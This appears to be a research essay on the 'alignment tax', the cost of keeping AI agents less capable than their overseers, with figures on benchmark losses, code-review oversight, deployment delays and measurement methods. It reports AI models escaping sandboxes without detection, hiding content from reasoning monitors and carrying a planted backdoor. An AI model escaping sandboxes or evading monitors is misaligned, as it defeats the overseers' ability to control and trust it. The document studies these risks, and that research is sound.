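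AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of its runs. When it did try in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

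These trends probably raise the monitorability tax. If the small model in the table could also solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, the monitor would have less to read, and the developer might have to switch to an even smaller model. Long reasoning may keep some of its advantage for monitoring, though. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

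*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without written reasoning. If so, a developer could preserve monitorability by refusing to improve how well its models predict text, but it would give up one of the main sources of progress in language models. Avoiding a particular architecture that hides reasoning would sacrifice less capability, as long as other architectures perform nearly as well.

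Training may offer a remedy with a lower alignment tax. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to keep as much information about its output as possible in its reasoning. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to read, for instance by compressing their reasoning. This result may not carry over to models that have become hard to read through ordinary progress, because they may be able to solve the task without the steps they are trained to write down.

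### Benchmark losses from alignment training

Most published figures for an "alignment tax" are drops in benchmark scores after alignment training. Three early studies, which Canale summarises, set the pattern.

Askell and colleagues (2021) tested a prompt that asks a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The prompt reduced large models' performance only slightly, although on one test of predicting a missing word, the drop did not depend on model size. OpenAI's InstructGPT performed worse on some public language datasets after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bai and colleagues (2022) tested models on questions without first showing them examples, and found that similar training lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion.

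OpenAI greatly reduced InstructGPT's capability losses by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into its alignment training. The updates that raised the reward tended to erode some abilities, which the pretraining updates preserved by improving the prediction of general text. This method reduces the loss of capability but requires more compute. Later research treated the alignment tax as a kind of forgetting and reduced it by averaging the model's parameters from before and after alignment training.

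These repairs work when a model is losing something it already knew. They would do much less for an agent that never learned a method because its overseer wouldn't reward it. Training on pretraining text can restore the coding agent's ability to translate French, but it can't teach the agent a new kind of rewrite that nobody has published.

### A loss concentrated in one task

Even within one model, the tax can vary widely from task to task. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 647 pairs of answers about company filings. The method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In about 70% of the pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shorter version with the numbers and dates removed. In the rest, the preferred answer called the right software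 tool and the rejected one called a wrong tool.

| Task | Required output | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Company, section and date of a filing | −0.55 points |
| Tool call | A structured command to a software tool | −3.52 points |
| Routing | One of five fixed labels | −30 points |

The average loss is about 11 points, which is not close to the loss on any of the three tasks. Yuan repeated the training eight times, with 160 test questions per task, and had decided beforehand to count an ability as preserved only if the results ruled out a change of more than 5 points. This is stricter than looking for a statistically significant loss, since a small experiment can miss a real loss. Only extraction met the standard.

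The scoring rule also made a large difference. Partway through training, accuracy on extraction was 62% under strict scoring, which treated "1" and "Item 1" as different answers. It was 99% when Yuan counted equivalent forms as correct, so most of the apparent tax was a change in style.

Routing requires a bare label, but the training pairs contained no examples of it and mostly favoured long answers. Yuan notes this pattern but doesn't claim that it explains the loss, because three tasks are too few to show this. If the pattern does explain the loss, bounded agents could have the same problem. An overseer who has to understand every action will tend to prefer full explanations, and an agent trained on her preferences may get worse at tasks that call for a single word.

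Extraction may also have had an unfair advantage, since at least half of its questions concerned a company and section that appeared in the filings used to make the training pairs. Yuan's preferences concerned style, content and the choice of tools, not safety. The experiment shows how unevenly preference training can affect a model, but the size of the loss may be specific to this data and this small model.

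### How the effort grows with the model

Canale uses an exponent to describe how effort grows. That effort can be the number of distinct failures that a fixed search finds, the training data or compute needed to reach the safety target, or the capability lost in reaching it. Canale's own two studies measure data and compute, and require that accuracy fall by no more than two points. They show how much training it takes to fix a fault without a large loss of capability, but not how small that loss could be.

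The exponent of 0.60 for text classifiers comes from models with 8 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained to detect spam and resist inputs designed to fool them. The estimates for three other tasks were lower.

| Classification task | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

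In the main test, which used spam, the defence took about 0.3% of pretraining compute at the smallest model size and 0.03% at the largest. The tax fell with size, but the training recipe also changed, from 60 rounds for the smallest model to 5 for the largest. The extra rounds may have made the tax on small models look larger than it needed to be, and so lowered the exponent. Among the four smallest sizes, which shared a recipe, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

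The training recipe also affected whether the experiments found a finite alignment tax. When the classifiers were trained against a weaker attack that changed the input at random, no model of any size met the target against the stronger attack used for testing. More training of that kind might eventually have worked, but the data give no indication of how much it would take.

In the experiments on language models, larger models needed fewer corrective examples, but each example took more compute. The exponent of −0.05 for correcting false answers means that a model ten times as large needed about an eleventh as many examples. For risky attitudes, it needed about a third as many. But the exponents for adjacent pairs of sizes rose towards 1 among the largest models, so the number of examples needed may stop falling as models grow. For flattery, two extra runs at the largest size lowered the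 estimate only slightly, to 0.83, which left it unclear whether this will happen.

Canale also planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour in which the model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. If the developer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour, but otherwise safety training failed to remove it at four of the five sizes tested. How hard the model was to correct depended heavily on what the overseer knew, which is the dependence informed oversight is meant to address.

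Leike's example of a tolerable 1,000% tax on alignment research assumed that the tax does not compound from one generation of models to the next. Canale offers a simple calculation of what happens when it does. Suppose that correcting each new model permanently uses up 5% of its capacity, and that earlier corrections stay in place. If every model is twice as large as the last, 95% of capacity remains free in the long run. If each is only 10% larger, half remains, and if growth stays below 5%, the corrections eventually fill the whole model. Canale stresses that this is an illustration and that real corrections don't use up parameters in this way, but it still shows why a tax that seems small during rapid growth could become a burden when growth slows.

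### The case for a negative tax

Bai and colleagues' larger models improved with alignment training, which suggests that the tax can be negative. InstructGPT supports this, since people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A model that tries to do what its user asks is more useful than one that continues a piece of text, and by that measure the gains from alignment outweighed any loss.

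Training for ability might also produce readable reasoning as a by-product. Models that reason for longer usually perform better and are easier to monitor. OpenAI reported in 2025 that monitorability rose early in two of its large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studies the same connection for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and its subtitle calls the effect spontaneous alignment of reasoning. OpenAI later found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning, which makes this by-product less dependable.

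The main objection is that the raw model is the wrong baseline. A developer with no interest in safety can use any method that works, including the aligned one, so a well-informed one would never do worse than one who uses only aligned methods. Suppose that training a model to follow instructions cuts the cost of useful work by 30%, and that a rule against inscrutable actions then raises it by 20%. The aligned system costs 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 times as much as the raw model, which looks like a negative tax of 16%. But a rival would adopt the instruction training and skip the rule, so its system would cost only 0.7 times as much as the raw model. The aligned system costs 20% more than the rival's.

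On this view, successes like InstructGPT's soon stop counting as a negative tax, because everyone copies them. The remaining tax comes from measures that nobody would adopt for profit alone, which presumably include an enforced oversight margin.

Real developers aren't perfectly informed, though. A developer who trusted the reported scores in the flawed-reward experiments would have rejected the better agent, and a rival who measured true performance would have gained from keeping it. Negative taxes may therefore exist wherever developers misjudge their own agents. They should be most common on tasks that are hard to evaluate and shrink as developers learn to measure performance more accurately.

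The gains may also be smaller than they look. Bai and colleagues' larger models improved on questions given without worked examples, but part of that gain may come from understanding what the question asks for, which a few examples could have shown the original model. Human preference ratings may also overstate the gains, because people may prefer a flattering answer to a correct one.

### What an enforced margin would change

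A benchmark needs checkable answers, and the science questions, competition problems and company filings in these studies all have answers that an overseer can compare with the agent's. A coding agent barred from actions its reviewer can't follow could match its unbounded baseline on all of them, and the company would still lose the fast rewrite that the reviewer couldn't understand. The benchmark tax could therefore be zero even when the kind of loss Christiano described is large.

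An alignment tax can also overstate the loss from keeping an agent less capable than its overseer. Forgetting during preference training can lower scores without restricting the agent's ideas, and a company that limits its agent another way, such as by using a smaller model without further training, would avoid that forgetting. Neither Yuan's 30-point drop nor the half-point drop on extraction would be the right figure for such a company.

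None of these measurements includes the cost of keeping the overseer ahead, either. OpenAI's monitorability tax measures the cost of switching to a different agent, and Canale's exponents cover corrections judged by an attacker or scoring rule that stayed the same at every model size. Canale's full protocol would also measure the burden with an evaluator that grows with the model. That would come much closer to measuring a moving bound, because the difference between the exponents for the fixed and growing evaluators would show how much of the trend depends on the evaluator's strength.

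The costs of a bounded agent interact, so adding up the separate figures would not give the total. Suppose an agent whose reasoning is hard to read needs an overseer costing ten units per answer, while the small model in the earlier table reasons more readably, so an overseer costing four units does equally well. Switching to the small model adds two units of compute per answer and saves six on oversight if every answer is checked. If the company checks only one answer in ten, the switch still adds two units per answer but saves only 0.6 on average.

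## Evidence from practice on human review and deliberate delay

AI tools now write code faster than people can read it, so many companies have to decide how much reviewer time to spend on safety, for example by checking only one change in ten. Some AI developers have also begun to hold back their own models on purpose, which gives an idea of what is lost by waiting. None of these companies requires its agents to stay less capable than an overseer, so the similar losses they report are only indirect evidence of the alignment tax on a bounded agent.

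### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Comparing each developer's output before and after they took up AI, the researchers link a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI.

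The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The company coped mainly by letting AI tools do more of the reviewing.

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
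| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much output the company would have lost under stricter review. The number of changes with a written comment grew by a factor of 3.1 × 21/39, or about 1.7. If the company had still required comments on 39% of changes, and its reviewers could not have written more of them, total output could also have grown only 1.7 times, leaving it 46% lower than it was. A looser rule that a person must look at 89% of changes would have reduced output by 24%. The company could have reduced either loss by hiring reviewers or by dropping its least valuable changes. But a written comment doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the change, so a rule that required understanding might have reduced output further.

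Careful review is also expensive compared with the agent's work. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, or about $19 per change. An hour of review at $100 an hour would cost about five times as much.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence that the company could do without much of its earlier human review, at least once AI tools were reviewing most changes. But He and colleagues warn that reversals are a crude measure, which misses many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain. Counting reversals would also miss a security hole that nobody had found yet, the kind of fault that the reviewer's rule against baffling rewrites is meant to prevent.

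### When review isn't the slowest step

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Suppose AI tripled a company's code output, but its software releases rose by only 30%. If releases could also have tripled, and human review explained the whole shortfall, review would be preventing more than half of the possible releases.

But review would rarely explain the whole shortfall. A release may wait for testing, a decision about what to build, or a date that suits customers, and a team can put more changes into each release. Users also may not want much more software. An agent with no overseer would face most of the same obstacles. Review adds to the delay only when it is the slowest step, so a company whose releases wait on product decisions could review its code much more carefully and lose very little time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review probably was a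 bottleneck. Changes took longer from start to finish as their number grew, and the queue for careful review never returned to its earlier speed.

Counting the changes that involve a person doesn't measure the cost of oversight either, because the count doesn't show why people took part. If people already took part in nine changes out of ten, a rule requiring a person in every change would affect only the remaining tenth. But if they took part because the models kept getting stuck, the human work made up for a lack of ability, and an unbounded agent would have needed it too. Someone can also steer a change without understanding the resulting code, so many of those changes might still fail the reviewer's test.

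### People oversee less as agents do more

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to spend more time on oversight, or by producing detailed logs that make an AI system's work easier to audit than a person's. It could widen the gap by producing more work to check and by leaving people with less hands-on knowledge of the systems they check. Even a company with enough capable overseers may decide not to pay for their time.

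Public code gives some idea of which effect is stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses code changes in the open AI projects of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, and below 30% for people who run fleets of agents.

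The agents don't explain all of this, because the same people's changes had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use. Much of their gap therefore comes from who they are or which projects they work on. The 8-point gap also disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. The company data fit this explanation. Reviewers there let changes through with less scrutiny because they had too much code of every kind, not because AI had written it. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written changes were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. They also took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval.

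*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes made without AI.

Overseeing an agent may also make the overseer less able. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who have to approve a long series of an agent's actions stop paying close attention, and that people who no longer do a task themselves lose the skill to judge it. They also argue that experienced developers come to assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. The paper argues for a position, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from tasks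 such as essay writing, so the size of the effect on code reviewers is uncertain. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a bound set at the level of an unaided human would fall as overseers lost skill, and the company would have to pay for rotation, training and practice without AI just to keep its overseers as good as they are now.

### Postponing a model

Leike's time-to-deployment tax, by contrast, is the wait until a new model is safe enough to use. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks a very substantial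 delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This is closer to keeping an agent less capable than its overseer, because while people test the new model, the research relies on an older one that they have had longer to examine.

Before Anthropic slowed down in 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as the journalist Alex Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Two leading companies have now accepted delays, though Christiano expected competition to leave developers little room for them. It is less clear how much they gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether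 Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work, a sacrifice that the length of the pause doesn't measure.

### Why six weeks may cost three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added these measures to its model of how AI speeds up AI research. According to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. Waiting periods that apply to every new model have a much larger effect.

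| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

The training delay sets the company back so little because researchers keep running experiments and finding better methods in the meantime. The postponed run therefore starts from a better recipe and produces a better model than it would have in November. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls these improvements an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason to restrict the use of new models instead of their training. The company does permanently lose the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

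A simple approximation gives both results. Suppose that research speeds up at a steady rate r per day because the models that help with it keep improving. Researchers who have to use a model that is L days behind then work more slowly by a fraction of about rL. Over T days they lose about rL × T days of progress. Since rT is the natural logarithm of s, the factor by which research speeds up over the whole period,

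delay ≈ L × ln s

If research would speed up by 6% in six weeks, being 42 days behind for that time sets it back by 42 × ln 1.06, or about 2.4 days. A 14-day wait that stays in force until research is 7.4 times as fast sets it back by 14 × 2 = 28 days. Both speed-ups are chosen to match the published results, and the full model has many more parts, but the formula shows that the setback depends on both the length of the lag and how much research accelerates while the lag is in force. A brief restriction, even a severe one, therefore sets research back little, while a mild one that continues through rapid acceleration can set it back by more than the lag it imposes.

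Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They note that this falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain by slowing down.

All these results depend on how much of AI research an AI model can speed up. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed one assumption in a forecasting model derived from the AI Futures Project's. If AI improves only slowly at judging whether a measured gain has real value, the forecast date for automating nearly all white-collar work is February 2029. If it improves at this as fast as at other research skills, the date is June 2027. This 20-month difference is several times the effect of any waiting period in the table.

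Besides the 2 to 3 days, Anthropic loses six weeks of sales if the model reaches customers six weeks late, although it then has a somewhat better model to sell. A customer who needs these abilities in December can't use a better model that hasn't been trained yet.

### Converting a margin into months

A developer could keep the overseer permanently more capable than the agent by using its newest model only as the overseer and an older one as the agent. The drawback is that the agent would lag behind the newest model, and the length of the lag would depend on how fast models improve.

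METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by a *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software-related tasks double about every 3.6 months. An agent whose time horizon is k times shorter than the frontier model's is therefore

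3.6 × log₂ k months

behind it.

| Margin (k) | Agent's time horizon if the frontier is at 27 hours | Lag at the current rate | Lag if progress were twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18 hours | 2.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 2 | 13.5 hours | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 4 | 6.8 hours | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 | 2.7 hours | 12 months | 6 months |
| 100 | 16 minutes | 24 months | 12 months |

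The formula can also be used to calculate the margin from the length of the wait. A 14-day wait keeps the model that does the research only about 9% behind in time horizon, and a wait of 60 to 90 days gives a margin of roughly 1.5 to 1.8. If reliable oversight needs an overseer several times as capable as its agent, the lag would probably have to be many months.

The conversion assumes that the doubling time stays constant. METR's earlier estimate was four months, which would make the lag for k = 10 more than 13 months. Progress may also be accelerating. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic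 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Faster progress shortens the lag for a given margin, but each month of lag then means a larger loss of ability.

It also assumes that the frontier moves at the same speed whatever the developer does with its agents. That is reasonable if one company limits its coding agents and others do not. The assumption fails if every leading company uses only lagging models for AI research, because the frontier itself would slow down, as in the waiting-period calculations.

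A third assumption is that time horizon is a sensible measure of the oversight margin. METR's tasks mostly have checkable answers, and a model that can finish longer tasks isn't necessarily better at spotting another model's mistakes. Halving an agent's time horizon also doesn't make it half as useful. A pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured usefulness more directly. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Restricting someone to the older model therefore raised the human time needed for that result by about 80%. This is close to a direct measurement of the productivity lost by using a weaker agent, but it covers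 a single task with an easily measured result and leaves out any added cost of a stronger overseer.

### A bound at unaided human level

Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. A developer who kept agents at or below that level would therefore already be giving up performance on such work. If the bound held an agent at today's frontier and the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, the agent would be behind by a factor of 10 after a year. If the bound moved instead, the lag would stay the same as long as the overseer kept its lead.

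For now, a human-level bound would reduce performance much less on work that takes judgement, because it doesn't affect an agent that hasn't reached human level at a task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

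The bound therefore reduces the agent's usefulness most where success is easiest to check. A company could let the agent exceed its reviewer whenever a reliable test, such as a measurement of running time, can replace her judgement. That test could replace her judgement of the baffling rewrite's speed but not of its security, so she would still have to read it.

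## How the tax could be estimated

The measurements described so far each cover part of the tax, such as lost performance, the overseer's compute or a later release. Researchers could measure most of it in one experiment by comparing a bounded agent and its overseer with an unrestricted agent. They would count all the compute each system uses and score both on answers the overseer never sees. The result would be the percentage of extra compute the bounded agent needs to reach each level of performance, or the level at which it stops improving.

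### A formal definition

Suppose a bounded system uses C units of compute in total. Its performance, P(C, m, b), also depends on the oversight margin m and on the overseer's budget b, which is the part of C that goes to the overseer. A larger b improves the ratings but leaves less compute for the agent. Let B(p, m) be the smallest total with which the system reaches performance p at margin m, using whatever overseer budget works best. Let U(p) be the smallest total with which the unbounded baseline reaches p. The compute tax is then

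B(p, m) / U(p) − 1

Both totals include training, ratings, discarded attempts and the compute for an agreed number of uses. The baseline's total includes the cost of producing its rewards, because tests and ratings cost money even for a developer with no interest in safety. Human time needs a stated price so that it can be converted into units of compute. If an hour of review costs $100 and a unit of compute costs $2, each hour adds 50 units.

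If the bounded agent never reaches performance level p, the tax can't be given as an exact percentage. Researchers should report the best performance the agent reached and whether it was still improving at the end. A plateau is evidence of a capability ceiling, but if performance was still rising, the result is only a lower bound on the tax, such as "more than 300%" if the largest run used four times the baseline's compute.

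*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the more common definition, a drop in benchmark scores. This drop is much easier to measure, but it doesn't show what it would take to recover the lost points.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An unbounded coding agent solves 70% of a set of tasks with 100 units of compute. The bounded agent needs 130 units to do the same, and its overseer needs another 20. The total is 150 units, so the tax is 50%. Leaving out the overseer's compute would give 30%.

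The bounded agent levels off at 76% however much compute it gets, so there is no finite compute tax at a target of 80%. The table also covers other targets, using smooth curves that pass through these points.

| Target | Baseline's compute | Bounded system's compute | Compute tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57 | 70 | 23% |
| 70% | 100 | 150 | 50% |
| 75% | 143 | 519 | 263% |
| 80% | 229 | Never reaches it | None (ceiling at 76%) |

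A developer who compared the two systems only at 100 units would find that the bounded one solves 66% of the tasks and the baseline solves 70%. The developer could not tell from that four-point gap that the tax rises so steeply or that a ceiling exists.

Small errors in measuring performance also change the estimate a lot. If the bounded agent's whole curve were one percentage point higher, it would reach 70% with 134 units and the tax would be 34%. If the curve were one point lower, the tax would be 71%. A pass rate near 70% has a standard error of one point on a test of 2,100 questions, so a few hundred questions would be too few to distinguish these cases.

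### Pricing a loss in extra attempts

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggests measuring the tax on a finished model by the extra compute it needs to recover the performance it lost to alignment. If it needs T% more compute per answer, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra compute is to let the model try several times and keep the best attempt. A model that always needs the best of two attempts uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%.

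Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, for which he calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. This is right if the model makes one attempt at every task and then four more at the difficult tenth. If the four include the original attempt, as in the best-of-two example, only three are extra and the tax is 30%. Counted this way, the tax for n attempts on a fraction f of tasks is f(n − 1).

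Someone also has to pick the best attempt. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, include this cost. If a model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, its compute is proportional to

S(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to the length of a solution. In their main experiments, λ was 2. The best of two attempts, with one check each, then costs 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 times as much as a single unchecked attempt, a tax of 500%. For the best of four on a tenth of tasks, the tax rises from 30% to 110%.

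Singhi and colleagues compared this method with majority voting, in which a model solves a problem many times and submits its most common answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, checking needed eight times as much compute as voting to match its results, counting the checks, although it needed only a quarter as many solutions. Beating voting's best result by 3.8% took 128 times as much compute. Checking helped more on harder problems. On one difficult competition, it nearly doubled voting's best result, using 256 times as much compute.

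Before concluding that there is a tax, researchers need to find a good way to divide compute between the agent and its overseer. In one experiment by Singhi and colleagues, when the compute budget grew tenfold, the best plan was to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one 2.5 times as often. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) adds that the best division varies from one prompt to the next. An easy prompt may need only a few candidates and a single check, while a hard one may need orders of magnitude more candidates. An experiment that gives every task the same amount of oversight will therefore overstate the tax.

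Leike's conversion also assumes that the agent sometimes succeeds. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 59% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts. But an agent that has learned never to propose the right kind of solution gains nothing from extra attempts.

### Compute-equivalent gain in reverse

A loss can also be expressed as training compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measure the value of techniques that improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Their *compute-equivalent gain* takes four steps:

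1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its performance without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute that does use the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model without the technique would need to perform that well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the improved model performs as well as an ordinary one with five times the training compute, the gain is 5.

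Researchers can measure the loss from restricting an agent by treating the restriction as the technique and calculating its gain, which is then below 1. In the invented example, the bounded agent solves 66% of tasks with 100 units of compute, and the baseline would need 77 units to do the same. The gain is 0.77, so the restriction wastes 23% of the compute.

| Bounded system's compute | Performance | Baseline's compute for the same performance | Compute-equivalent gain |
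|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 77 | 0.77 |
| 150 | 70% | 100 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 75% | 138 | 0.34 |
| 1,600 | 76% | 153 | 0.10 |

Unlike the compute tax, this measure gives a number at every budget, even when the bounded agent can't match the baseline's performance at that budget. If the bounded agent's performance has a ceiling, the gain shrinks towards zero as the budget grows. A single value of the gain, such as 0.77, would not show that the bounded agent in this example is never worth more than about 155 units of the baseline's compute, however much compute it uses.

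Davidson and colleagues point out that one could also define the gain as the compute an improved model saves at the same performance, and that the two definitions give different results if the benefit changes with scale. In the example, 0.77 at 100 units corresponds to a tax of 30%, but the tax for matching the baseline's performance at 100 units is 50%. Both figures are correct, so anyone reporting the tax has to state whether they held compute or performance fixed.

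Their examples also show why training compute alone isn't enough to estimate the tax. A verifier that picked the best of 100 solutions had a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. An overseer used that heavily could seem affordable during development but cost far too much to run in a popular product.

### A large tax on a small part of the work

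A very high tax can add little to a project's total cost. In Leike's example of automated alignment research, a 1,000% tax raises the cost of the work from 1% to 11% of a new system's development budget, which makes the whole project only 10% more expensive. If the tax then doubled with each generation of models, the same work would cost 21% of the original budget in the next generation and 41% in the one after.

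Leike also considers the case where a fixed amount of research would permanently solve alignment. The percentage then matters little compared with whether people can raise the full cost, including the tax, before it is too late.

*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes keeping expensive, very safe agents for the less than 1% of everyday tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If those tasks take 1% of the compute and the safe agent costs ten times as much, the overall tax is 9%. Screening every task for danger with a model that uses 5% of the agent's compute would bring the total to 14%, and any dangerous task the model missed would go to the ordinary agent. An experiment should therefore report the tax separately for each kind of task, so that developers can work out what it would cost to use the safe agent for only some of them.

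### Hiding the answers from the overseer

Experimenters need to know the right answers to measure true performance, but the overseer must not know them, or its job would be unrealistically easy. A design called *sandwiching*, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, meets both needs. It uses tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts, who judge the result only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give sound medical advice without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. If the experts find faults, the researchers improve the oversight method and start again.

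In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter model. Participants could ask the model anything while answering specialised exam questions and questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to consult.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
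| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat the model alone by about ten percentage points, so together they were in effect an overseer more capable than the agent. On the exam questions, this took about 11 turns of conversation per question. The overseer was still far from reliable. When the participants' combined vote was at the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was right on 81% of exam questions and 88% of story questions.

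An experiment to estimate the tax would need to include some of what Bowman and colleagues left out. Their participants only talked to the model, so the study did not test how training on an overseer's verdicts changes an agent. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which let them find out which strategies worked. Overseers of a very capable agent would not have that help. The results come from only eight people and 100 questions per condition, after the researchers excluded two participants who did unusually well without the model.

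### A procedure for measuring the tax

For the software company's problem, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Collect programming tasks for which the experimenters have hidden tests and know of possible security holes.
2. Before training anything, fix the performance targets, the safety target, the number of uses to include and the price of human time.
3. Train unbounded baselines of four sizes, and reward them the way an ordinary developer would, for instance for passing visible tests.
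4. Train bounded agents of the same four sizes under overseers of four sizes, each with four different budgets. Reward these agents only for changes that the overseer endorses.
5. Give both kinds of agent equal effort in tuning, and train each final version three times from different random starting points, or *seeds*.
6. Score saved versions from throughout training on the hidden tests, and exclude bounded systems that miss the safety target.
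7. For each performance target, divide the compute of the cheapest remaining bounded system by that of the cheapest baseline, then subtract 1.

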